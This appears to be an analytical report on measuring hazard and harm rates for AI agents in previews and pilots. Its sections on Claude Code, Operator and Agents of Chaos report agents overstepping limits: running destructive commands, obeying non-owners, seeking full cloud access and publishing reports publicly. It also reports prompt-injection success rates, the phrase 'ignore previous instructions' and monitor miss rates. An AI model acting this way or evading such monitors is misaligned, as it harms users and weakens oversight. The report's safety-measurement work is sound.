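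In the general-release announcement, Anthropic described field evidence only as a source of examples. It trains Claude on a growing library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and "real-world monitoring". It did not state how many attacks came from monitoring or how much use it had monitored, so these attacks, like the 52 overeager actions, can't be converted into a rate.

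With general release, Claude in Chrome also began approving actions in the same way as auto mode in Claude Code, unless the user turns this off. Diario TI's *Anthropic abre Claude in Chrome a todos sus planes pagos* (2026) reports that Anthropic's safety guide still recommended avoiding sites with financial, medical, confidential or regulated information. If users follow that advice, even data from the general release will include little use on the sites where a successful attack could do the most damage.

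### How common are injections on the open web?

Outside researchers have measured something close to an encounter rate by searching web pages instead of agent sessions. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They then checked the matches to exclude tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They found injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

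If an agent read 20 randomly chosen pages per session, it would meet one of these injections about once in 6,200 sessions. At a success rate of 11.2%, an attack would succeed in about one session in 55,000. But the two rates describe different sets of attacks, and they need to describe the same one because the attacks that testers write are often stronger than those on ordinary websites. When Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the injections they had found to several models, the closed-source models followed them in only 5 of 800 runs, or 0.6%. At that rate, an attack would succeed in about one session in a million. The models only had to summarize a page, so an agent with more tools might behave differently.

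Most of the injections also would not count as hazardous situations. The most common type was an instruction to return random numbers. Many were in HTTP headers, the technical information a server sends with a page, so an agent that works from screenshots would never see them. In a separate scan of Common Crawl, Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business, and instructions meant to guide or deter AI systems. It also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands that would delete a user's files, though it thought these commands were unlikely to succeed.

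The web count could also be far too low. The researchers could have missed injections with unusual wording or in other languages, and the archive contains little content from behind a login. Email may be the most important gap, because anyone who knows a person's address can put text in front of an agent that reads their inbox, as in Anthropic's test with the deleted messages. A site could also show an attack only to AI agents and give the archive's crawler a harmless page.

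Users don't visit pages at random either. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites, and all the affected pages in the archive came from 285 hosts (individual site addresses). The average rate per page is therefore a poor guide to how often any one user will meet an affected page. Banking sites also had comparatively low rates, so blocking financial sites, as Anthropic did in its pilot, might prevent few encounters, though each of those could have been expensive.

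The rate also changes over time. Google found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. If that growth continued, the number would roughly triple in a year, and an encounter rate measured in an August 2025 preview would be badly out of date by general release. A developer would need to keep measuring the rate after the preview ends.

### OpenAI's Operator

In January 2025, OpenAI released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, as a research preview. The participants were ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month (Willison, 2025). OpenAI said it limited the group so that it could closely monitor real use (*Operator System Card*, 2025). Before the preview, it had given Operator to outside testers from 20 countries but advised them to avoid tasks that could cause real harm. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might therefore miss the worst risks.

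The agent refused some high-risk tasks, such as bank transactions and stock trades, and was supposed to ask before sending an email or making a purchase. On sensitive sites such as email services, OpenAI added a "watch mode" that paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the page. These restrictions made the preview safer but also removed or altered many of the situations a later, less restricted agent would meet.

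Before the preview, OpenAI ran the model without safeguards on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, and five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe. In those five, the model sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, set a medication reminder for the wrong date and ordered the wrong food.

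The rate of 5 serious errors per 100 tasks is closer to a field rate than the injection results are, because nobody was trying to make the agent fail and the rate includes the chance that a hazardous situation arises. But OpenAI had to guess which tasks people would choose. Three of the five serious errors involved email, so the rate could be quite different if real users gave the agent email tasks more or less often than OpenAI expected. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from errors by about 90%. If that reduction applied equally to serious errors, about one task in 200 would still go seriously wrong.

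OpenAI also tested 31 prompt-injection scenarios that had worked against earlier versions of the model. The final model was susceptible to 23% of them, compared with 62% without safeguards. A separate monitor scanned the screen and paused the agent if it detected a possible attack. It caught 99% of 77 attempts from testing sessions and wrongly flagged 46 (about 0.34%) of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use of Operator.

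Even at that rate, most pauses in the preview would probably have been false alarms. If one screen in 124,000 contained an injection, as in the web study, the monitor would raise about 416 false alarms for every real attack. To estimate an encounter rate, OpenAI would have to review the pauses and track changes in the monitor. After one testing session, for example, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a single day, which would increase the number of detected attacks by a quarter even if the true number stayed the same.

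Four months into the preview, OpenAI (2025) replaced the model behind Operator and repeated the same tests. Susceptibility to prompt injection fell from 23% to 20%, a difference of about one scenario out of 31. The agent asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases where it should have, up from 92%. OpenAI did not report how many errors or attacks users had encountered during those four months, though it had said it would use their feedback to improve safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes how it expanded the preview's controls for ChatGPT agent, which it introduced in July 2025.

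Developers may be able to discover new attacks without early users. In a post about its later browser agent, Atlas, OpenAI described finding new attack strategies internally before they appeared in the wild. This is valuable for defense, but it doesn't help estimate the encounter rate, because agents won't encounter these attacks in ordinary use until someone outside OpenAI starts using them.

### Google's Project Mariner

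Google used a trusted-tester program for Project Mariner, an experimental browser extension built on its Gemini model. In December 2024, only selected testers had access, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*. Google told Fast Company Middle East that the testers had more AI expertise than the general population, which might make them better at noticing when something had gone wrong.

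MediaPost's *Google Tests Project Mariner, An AI Agent That Can Make Purchases* reports that the early version could type, scroll and click only in the active browser tab, and that it asked for final confirmation before certain actions. It could fill a shopping cart but not place the order, so a lack of mistaken purchases during testing would not show how often an agent that can pay would make them. The prototype was also slow, taking almost 12 minutes in Google's demonstration to find contact details for four companies. An hour of testing therefore involved much less exposure to hazards than an hour with a faster agent would.

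Android Authority's *You can finally try Google's AI tool that controls your Chrome browser* (2025) reported that Google opened Mariner to AI Ultra subscribers in May 2025. Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* still described it then as a research prototype, available only in the US. The nearest thing to a public measure of exposure is the 20,000 users that Google's extension store listed for *Project Mariner Companion*, Google's add-on for the agent. That count doesn't measure how many tasks they ran, and Google doesn't appear to have published how many hazardous situations or unsafe actions occurred.

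### Finding a failure and estimating its frequency

Researchers can also use early access to test agents under deliberate attack. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework that connects a language model to tools, memory and messaging. Each agent had its own virtual machine, could run any command, and had access to email and the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers interacted with the agents, and the organizers encouraged them to try to break the systems.

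The resulting report describes 11 case studies of failure. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and ran destructive commands. In one case, an agent was supposed to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting the email that contained it. It disabled its email client without properly checking that the information was gone.

Shapira and colleagues claim to show that these vulnerabilities exist, which often takes only one counterexample. They do not claim to have measured how common the vulnerabilities are. The report also describes five cases in which the agents resisted, for example by refusing to help with email spoofing. The agents therefore failed in 11 of the 16 cases, or 69%, but this does not estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use. The researchers chose informative cases and left out many other interactions. The participants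 could also keep changing their approach until something worked, which few ordinary users would do.

A hostile test can reveal a real flaw in an agent that users never encounter during a preview. Suppose a stranger tries to impersonate the agent's owner in one session out of 100,000, and the agent is fooled half the time. A preview of 10,000 sessions would have only about a 10% chance of including any attempts, but a researcher who made ten independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

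A developer can search a preview's logs for situations that a hostile test has shown to be dangerous. After *Agents of Chaos*, for instance, it could count how often someone other than the owner gives an agent an instruction. These situations would be much more common than successful attacks, because they would include cases where the agent refused or the person meant no harm. Reviewers could then work out how many were hazardous, which would give the developer an encounter rate even if nobody had been harmed.

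## How do employees and early adopters differ from later users?

Even a perfect count of hazardous situations in a preview describes only the people who took part. If later users meet hazards at a different rate, the count will mislead the developer, an error that statisticians call selection bias. To see how large it can be, we can write the overall rate as an average over groups of users:

overall rate = sum over all groups of (the group's share of sessions × the group's hazard rate)

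Suppose software engineers run 90% of the sessions in a preview, and that they meet 2 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions while everyone else meets 10. After launch, engineers run only 30% of the sessions. With these invented figures, the rates are:

preview: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 per 10,000 sessions

launch: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 per 10,000 sessions

The launch rate is 2.7 times the preview rate, although the agent is the same and neither group has changed its habits. A larger preview with the same mix of people would still underestimate the launch rate, and the developer would be more confident in that estimate.

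The shares must be of sessions, not people. If engineers are 30% of the launch users but each runs five times as many sessions as anyone else, they account for 68% of sessions, and the launch rate is about 4.5. Use can be very uneven even within one profession. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares how much text people generated with OpenAI's coding agent Codex and with ChatGPT. Among engineers at organizations outside OpenAI, Codex accounted for 26.8% of the average engineer's output but 88.3% of the group's total, because the engineers who used Codex generated so much more text.

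### Who tries an agent first

Early users differ even from other members of their own profession. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied which Microsoft engineers began using Copilot CLI, a coding agent from Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, between January and April 2026. They had a list of every eligible engineer, so they could compare those who tried the agent with those who did not.

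Engineers' odds of trying the agent varied most with their colleagues' use of it. If more than a quarter of the people under an engineer's manager's manager had recently used the agent, the engineer had about three times the odds of trying it in a given week as an engineer with no colleagues who had. Engineers who had often used an earlier Copilot product in their code editor had 83% higher odds than those who never had. Engineers who submitted at least two sets of code changes a week had 34% higher odds than those who submitted none. Junior engineers had somewhat lower odds than mid-level ones.

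The mix of users also changed after people signed up. Engineers who had used Copilot in their editor were more likely to try the new agent but less likely to keep using it, while the busiest engineers were more likely to try it and to keep using it. The users in the second month of a preview may therefore differ from those in the first week, even if the developer invites nobody new.

Results from Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that early users come in clusters, though the study did not count hazards. If a preview spreads through a few teams, its users may share code and servers. One badly protected database could then raise the hazard rate for many of them, and a preview that happened to miss the teams using that database would give a much lower figure.

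A developer's own employees are further still from the typical user. Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, compared the company's staff with outside users in June 2026:

| Measure | OpenAI staff | Organizational accounts | Individual accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of either product who used Codex | nearly all | 17.3% | under 1% |
| Codex's share of output across Codex and ChatGPT | 99.8% | 63.3% | 16.5% |
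| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 10.7% | 67.4% | 63.9% |

OpenAI's employees can use Codex without limits and get training and tips from colleagues. The median employee had it working for 2.5 hours a day, while an employee at the 99th percentile ran several agents in parallel for a total of about 71 hours a day. If hazards arose at the same rate per agent-hour, the heavier user would meet about 28 times as many per day. A hazard rate per employee would therefore be a poor forecast for outside users, and a rate per agent-hour would be better.

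Johnston and colleagues say that OpenAI's usage is not typical of organizations today, but they think it may show what later use will look like. Use across jobs at outside organizations in mid-2026 resembled use at OpenAI in the second half of 2025. Individual users are also giving Codex larger tasks. The share who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026, according to a model's estimates. A rate measured on staff could therefore be more useful for predicting hazards a year after launch than in the first week. However, outside users may adopt the same habits without the same training or safeguards.

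### Skill, access and longer tasks

Engineers probably meet fewer hazards than other users, partly because their requests are more specific. An engineer is more likely to write "delete the local branches that I have already merged" than "clean up old branches", and the first request avoids the ambiguity that makes the second hazardous. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes tests with people who had never used an agent. Many were unsure what the agents could do, how much detail to give them, and what to do themselves while the agents worked. Some responded by writing very detailed instructions, so inexperienced users do not always make vague requests.

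Engineers are also more likely than later users to notice a mistake and to have a backup. These habits mostly prevent harm rather than hazards, so a preview used mainly by careful engineers could give a roughly correct hazard rate but a harm rate that is far too low.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) provides some evidence on user skill from about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model read each transcript and rated how expert the user seemed at the task. Novices' sessions ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. These figures measure task completion rather than safety, but a user who cannot steer an agent out of trouble is probably also worse at spotting a dangerous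 command.

Job titles predicted success less well than expertise did. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never programmed in Python but counts as an expert at a task because they can specify exactly which accounting rules the script must follow. A senior engineer can be a beginner when using an unfamiliar programming language. An AI developer that divides preview users only into engineers and others could miss much of the difference in skill.

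Agents took about 12 actions per request from an expert user, compared with about 5 per request from a novice. If every action were equally likely to meet a hazard, an agent would meet about 2.4 times as many hazards on an expert's request.

The greater danger may come from the systems that engineers' agents can access. Anthropic describes an internal agent that tried to shut down processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of programs running on a computing cluster). It had also queued deletions that would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of specialized chips. When another employee asked for read-only access to billing records, the agent tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. Auto mode's classifier blocked both attempts. Most people have no cluster or company cloud account for an agent to damage, so these hazards would become rarer as the user base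 widened.

If engineers' access raised their hazard rate more than their skill lowered it, the preview would overstate the launch rate. In the invented example, the two groups' rates could be swapped so that engineers meet 10 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions and the others meet 2. The preview rate would then be 9.2, about twice the launch rate of 4.4.

No developer appears to have published hazard rates by user group, so it isn't known whether estimates based on early users are too high or too low overall. The error probably depends on the kind of hazard. Compared with later use, previews used mainly by engineers are likely to involve more exposed credentials and shared servers, and fewer vague requests from people who don't know what a command will do. These differences could cancel out, so that the estimated total was about right but the rate for each kind of hazard was badly wrong.

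Consumers expose agents to hazards that a preview for engineers may barely include, such as access to a personal bank account or to the only copy of someone's photographs. Consumers also tend to start using agents later. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites research showing that people in knowledge-intensive occupations were the main users of an early browser agent, Perplexity's Comet. Anthropic has found that Claude's early adopters in less developed countries tend to be technical users or students, while use in mature markets becomes more casual and personal. The hazards that a developer's agents meet could therefore keep changing for years after launch.

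### How users change with experience

Users also change as they get used to an agent. The main evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which covers Claude Code as well as the sample of API tool calls. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions.

Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approving any of its actions in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the work an agent does in response to one message), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent as they gain experience, from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting.

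These differences could affect an early hazard count. A preview that lasts a few weeks contains many beginners, but a company's employees may have used its agent for a year. The employees would let it do more without asking, and permission settings can change how many hazards a developer sees. A developer also can't use interruptions as a substitute for a hazard count. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical information or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

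The comparison does not prove that experience caused the change. It covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it on February 18, 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start, and people who disliked it may have stopped before reaching 750. The default setting at the time also required users to approve every action, so part of the increase may only reflect how long people take to change a setting.

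Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in the API sample, and no other field made up more than a few percent. Even a sample from thousands of customers therefore provides relatively little evidence about agents in medicine, law or finance. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to test and review, so people in other fields may come to trust agents more slowly.

The study is also limited to one company's models. Claude classified the data, which the researchers could not inspect directly for privacy reasons. They found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none and could not reliably distinguish real actions from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security evaluations. The user base was also changing quickly, doubling between January and mid-February 2026.

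### Pilots inside companies

When a company pilots an agent, it makes many of the decisions that individual users would otherwise make. Administrators can set a default permission mode for everyone, restrict which systems the agent can reach, record what it does, and choose which tasks to try first.

Anthropic describes several customers with such controls. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, engineers block the most dangerous commands outright, including commands that delete a folder and its contents. Gusto routes its agents' connections to outside tools through a central checkpoint that limits what the agents can do. One of its cloud engineers leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Garner Health gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees, but with standard workflows and monitoring. Its platform engineering manager said it would be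 "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without monitoring.

A hazard rate measured at companies like these would probably underestimate the rate for a freelancer with no administrator or central checkpoint. The choice of tasks could lower the measured rate further. Nuro's overnight agents work on problems with a measurable score for progress, which leaves less room to misunderstand what the user wants. Anthropic also chose to feature these customers in a post promoting auto mode, so they may be more careful than the average company.

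Company pilots can also include hazards that individual users rarely face. Garner Health's agents connect to systems that hold sales records, support requests and company data, so one mistake could expose information about many customers. Developers should therefore estimate hazard rates separately for companies and individuals, without assuming that either is safer.

A pilot with every employee, as at Garner Health, includes people in sales and finance whom an engineering pilot would miss, but it still can't show how those people would behave without the company's controls.

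### Reweighting by group

If a developer knows which groups are too common in its preview, it can correct for this with post-stratification. Pollsters use this method when, for example, too few young people answer a survey. They calculate the result separately for each group and then combine the results according to each group's share of the whole population. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, gives the formula:

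estimated rate = (N₁ × r₁ + N₂ × r₂ + …) ÷ (N₁ + N₂ + …)

N₁ is the number of sessions the first group will run after launch, and r₁ is the hazard rate measured for that group in the preview. N₂, r₂ and so on are the same quantities for the other groups.

Suppose the invented preview had 100,000 sessions. Engineers ran 90,000 of them and met 18 hazardous situations, or 2 per 10,000 sessions. Other users ran 10,000 and met 10. If engineers make up 30% of the launch population, the method gives the correct rate of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 per 10,000 sessions. This is equivalent to counting each non-engineer session seven times and each engineer session as one third of a session.

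The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 10 situations that non-engineers encountered. That count could easily have been 6 or 14 by chance, which would have made the estimate 4.8 or 10.4. A developer can reduce this problem by inviting more people from groups that will be large after launch, even if they are harder to recruit than engineers.

Post-stratification requires the developer to record which group each session belongs to and to know how large each group will be after launch. Pfeffermann's *Comment* (2007) on Gelman's article calls the second requirement a potentially strong assumption even for ordinary surveys. Nobody knows the mix of users for a product that hasn't launched, so a developer should calculate the estimate for several possible mixes. In the example, the estimate is 6.0 if engineers run half of the sessions and 9.2 if they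 run a tenth.

Every group in the launch population must also appear in the preview, because post-stratification is undefined when a group has no rate to reweight (Hartman, Hazlett and Sterbenz, 2021, *kpop*). Suppose the launch population is 30% engineers, 50% other office workers and 20% people using the agent on home computers, and the preview included no home users. If the rate per 10,000 sessions is 2 for engineers and 10 for office workers, those two groups contribute 5.6 to the total. A rate of 1 for home users would bring the total to 5.8 and a rate of 50 would bring it to 15.6, and the preview provides no evidence about which is closer.

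Statisticians can produce estimates for a group missing from the data with a model that borrows information from similar groups, as Gelman's *Rejoinder* (2007) recommends. For example, a developer might assume that home users resemble office workers with the same level of experience. That may be reasonable, but the estimate for home users would then be based on the assumption rather than on observations of them.

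The hardest requirement to meet is that the people who took part resemble the rest of their group. The few non-engineers who join a preview of a coding agent may be unusually confident with computers. If they meet 10 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions but the non-engineers who arrive later meet 20, the launch rate will be 14.6 per 10,000, and reweighting will still give 7.6. This error can't be detected from the calculation, because every input is correct for the preview.

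Sometimes the developer could have recorded the missing characteristic. Hartman and colleagues discuss polls before the 2016 US presidential election, some of which were wrong because pollsters did not adjust for education. Other pollsters adjusted for education but often overlooked the specific combination of white voters in the Midwest with less education. A developer could make a similar mistake by adjusting separately for job and for access to live systems, while overlooking non-engineers who have that access.

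Even detailed records of early participants may not be enough to predict results for later ones. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, examined a US energy-saving program run as 111 randomized trials covering 8.6 million households. He used detailed data on households in the first ten trials to predict the results of the next 101, and the predictions were substantially too optimistic. Utilities in more environmentalist areas had been more likely to adopt the program, and their customers responded to it more strongly. Utilities had also started with households that used more energy, so the program became less effective as it expanded.

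The companies that try an agent first may differ from later customers in much the same way. They may have better backups, more cautious managers or staff who enjoy experimenting, and a developer might have no record of any of these. Adjustment can account for characteristics that researchers measure, but measuring all the relevant ones is very difficult, according to a World Bank blog post on Allcott's research.

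### Who reports an incident

So far, the example has assumed that the developer finds every hazardous situation. If the developer relies on users to report them, one group can appear to have a higher rate only because its members report more. Employees who know how an agent works are more likely to recognize a strange action and to know whom to tell. They may also feel responsible for improving the product. An outside user may assume that the action was intended, or may stop using the agent.

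Expertise can also reduce reporting. An engineer who restores a deleted file in ten seconds may not think the incident worth mentioning. Some employees may not report an incident because they are embarrassed that they gave the agent careless instructions or too much access. A developer therefore can't assume that its staff report more than outside users, and which group reports more may depend on how serious the incident is.

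Differences in how readily people comment may have affected one result in Anthropic's study of expertise. Managers had the highest rate of verified success, slightly above software engineers. This may reflect skill at giving instructions, but one of the signs of success was that the user confirmed it in the conversation, and Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

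Reweighting can make an estimate worse when some groups report a larger share of the hazards they meet than others, because it treats a difference in reporting as a difference in hazards. Suppose engineers and other users both meet 10 hazardous situations per 10,000 sessions, but engineers report half of them and other users report a tenth. The reported rates are then 5 and 1. In a preview with 90% engineers, the overall reported rate is 4.6. Reweighting to 30% engineers lowers it to 2.2, even further below the true rate of 10.

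To avoid this, a developer can search every group's logs in the same way, whether or not anyone complained, and estimate recall separately for each group. This would find many of the incidents that users fixed without reporting, but not all. For example, an engineer may restore a deleted file outside the agent's session, and the log would then show only an ordinary delete command.

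## How do permission settings change the count?

The same agent with the same users can produce different counts under different permission modes. The mode determines who judges a risky command before it runs, if anyone does, so the same command could reach the developer as a refusal, a block or an accident. The mode also affects how long the agent works, and so how many hazards it could meet.

### The modes of Claude Code

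Claude Code, the program around Anthropic's model, enforces permissions, so changing the settings can alter what an agent does without changing the model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the options. In manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) or reach the network. A looser mode allows file edits in the project folder without approval but still requires it for most shell commands. In plan mode, the agent investigates and proposes changes, then waits for the user to approve the plan.

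Users can also write an allow-rule, which approves a kind of action in advance. A narrow rule might cover only the command that runs a project's tests. A rule that covers every shell command removes most of the prompts, even though the session is still in manual mode.

In bypass mode, the agent acts without approval. Rules that forbid an action still apply, and by default Claude Code intervenes before a few extreme commands, such as deleting the user's home directory. Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated environments where the agent can't damage the host machine.

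Auto mode replaces the user's approval with a classifier's. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, but it ignores any broad enough to let arbitrary code run. It then allows read-only actions and ordinary edits in the project folder. The classifier judges nearly everything else. Anthropic gives it the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

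OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the agent works inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewing agent decides whether to allow any request to go beyond it.

### Attempts, decisions and results

A developer can count unsafe actions when the agent attempts them, when somebody decides on them, or when they run. The modes differ in which of these steps leave a record:

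| Mode | Who decides on a risky command | What a full log can contain |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | The user | The attempt, the approval or refusal, and the result |
| Manual with a broad allow-rule | A rule written earlier | The attempt and the result, but no judgment of that command |
| Auto | The classifier, in most cases | The attempt, the verdict and, after approval, the result |
| Bypass | Nobody, in most cases | The attempt and the result |

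A developer that counted only refusals and blocks would find almost none in bypass mode, where nearly every unsafe action runs.

Niemi, writing for the software company Elastic, lists separate log events in Claude Code for the decision on a tool call and for its result. Anthropic's logs also distinguish decisions made by a user from those made by a setting or a script. Anthropic can also export the permission mode and the classifier's verdict for Cowork, its agent for office work. But companies have to turn on Claude Code's logging themselves, and by default it leaves out prompts and the details of tool calls. A log might therefore show that somebody approved a shell command but not what the command was.

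An action can be denied even when it isn't dangerous. In auto mode, Claude Code denies an action if the server meant to judge it returns no verdict. If a script runs a recent version of Claude Code without setting a mode, the session starts in manual mode and denies any call that needs approval, unless the developer has set up something to approve it. Anthropic reports that users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, and many of those users probably just want a different plan.

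A count of permission decisions also leaves out hazardous situations in which the agent asks for clarification before doing anything risky. Auto mode makes these questions less common because it encourages the agent to keep working. Suppose an agent receives 20 vague clean-up requests. It asks about 15 in manual mode and 5 in auto mode, and guesses at the rest. The hazard rate is the same in both modes, but auto mode produces 15 guesses that could lead to unsafe actions, compared with 5 in manual mode.

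### Denials and longer runs

A denial can end a run before the agent meets later hazards. Suppose a task takes 200 tool calls and 1% of calls lead to a hazardous situation, a rate set unrealistically high to make the effect easy to see. Without interruptions, the agent meets two hazards per run on average. If the agent acts unsafely in half of these situations, and the user denies the action and abandons the task each time, the average run lasts about 127 calls and includes only 1.3 hazards. The rate per run falls by more than a third, while the rate per tool call stays at 1%.

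The rate per tool call can also be misleading if the dangerous steps come late in a task, such as when the agent deploys finished code. Runs that end early would then contain mostly safe steps, so a preview in which cautious users often stopped the agent would underestimate the rate for customers who let it finish.

Many denials don't end the run. OpenAI gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from its internal use of Codex. The agent took 9,280 inside the sandbox and sent the other 720 for review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 requests instead of 3. This roughly matches OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often with Auto-review.

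An agent that carries on after an obstacle can create a new hazard. In one case at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. An agent may also respond to a block by trying several variations of the same action before it gives up. The developer should group blocks that come from the same situation, because otherwise a persistent agent will seem to have met more hazards than one that gives up at once.

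Anthropic has also changed how Claude Code handles an unattended run that reaches the limit on blocks. It originally ended the run, but now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. The same task can therefore produce more blocks, and perhaps more hazards, than it did at launch.

Freer modes also lead people to give agents different work. An engineer at Nuro told Anthropic that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it worked until 5 a.m. At Gusto, work across several code repositories used to stall whenever the agent needed permission to open another folder, but now it runs without interruption. An agent can therefore reach files and systems that it might never have reached while waiting for approval. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so at a constant hourly hazard rate it would meet nine times as many hazards before a person next looked at the session.

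### How customers used the settings in mid-2026

Manual approval was Claude Code's default until August 2026, but many customers had loosened it. When Anthropic announced the change, it reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts; an earlier post had given 93%. Most requests are routine and a careful reader would approve them too, so these figures don't prove that people approve without reading.

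As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, a share growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have rules that are nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of the rule-writers, about 24% of active users had a broad rule. Either way, sessions in manual mode include many commands that nobody reviewed.

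Anthropic also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. This is a poor measure of exposure because it counts a single click on a harmless command the same as daily use of bypass mode. The share of interactive sessions that started in bypass mode, 25%, is more useful. But if those sessions averaged three times as many tool calls as the others, they would contain half of all calls.

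### People and the classifier on the same commands

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who caught 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands while auto mode caught 89%, provides the most direct evidence of how well people screen commands. The testers knew that they were under evaluation, but not which behavior the study measured. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no damage. The full results show how far the testers and auto mode agreed:

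| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands auto mode missed, the testers caught only 6, or 5%. If people like them had reviewed every command the classifier approved, they would have added little protection.

Because Anthropic knew how many dangerous commands there were, we can also use the results to check capture-recapture. If we treat the testers and the classifier as two detectors, the method gives an estimate of 143 × 937 ÷ 137, or about 978 commands, but there were actually 1,053. The estimate is too low because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The 7% error is small, but these commands were all clearly dangerous, and the error could be much larger if some were subtle.

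Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. A developer therefore can't correct a count of refusals with a single recall rate. Ten refusals would correspond to about 59 dangerous commands at the early rate but about 200 at the late one.

The artificial setting could have biased the results in either direction. Testers had no code of their own at risk, but knowing about the evaluation may have made them more careful. The planted command may also have had little to do with the task, while an overeager action in real use often looks like a sensible next step. Anthropic did not report how often testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused every command would have caught all the dangerous ones.

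The classifier's recall depends heavily on the type of case. It missed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic's staff. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode with 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. They report a miss rate of 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%). They attribute the difference to the workload and don't consider the figures contradictory. They ran the test in April 2026 or earlier, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier, so its miss rate on the same prompts may now be different.

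A change in the mix of requests could look like a change in the agent's behavior. Suppose the classifier catches 83% of ordinary unsafe actions and 19% of those that follow from ambiguous requests. If the share that follows from ambiguous requests grows from a tenth of unsafe actions to half, overall recall falls from 77% to 51%. The number of blocks then falls by a third, even though the agent attempts just as many unsafe actions. This could happen as a product spreads from engineers to people who phrase their requests less precisely.

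Improvements to the classifier also change the count. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding trajectories, and Anthropic strengthened auto mode in response. Auto mode's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, which would raise the number of blocked attacks by nearly 6% even if the agent stayed the same. Anthropic has also replaced the classifier's default model. To compare a preview with later use, a developer could run one fixed version of the classifier over the logs from both periods.

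A permission mode can also matter much more for one model than for another. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against several agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.0% of attempts succeeded when Codex had full access and 5.8% succeeded in Auto-review mode. With three Claude models, no attempts succeeded in auto mode, but an average of only 0.09% succeeded in bypass mode, so auto mode had few successful attacks to prevent. The testers had optimized the attacks against an earlier Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review soon after the test.

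### Serious harm in flagged sessions

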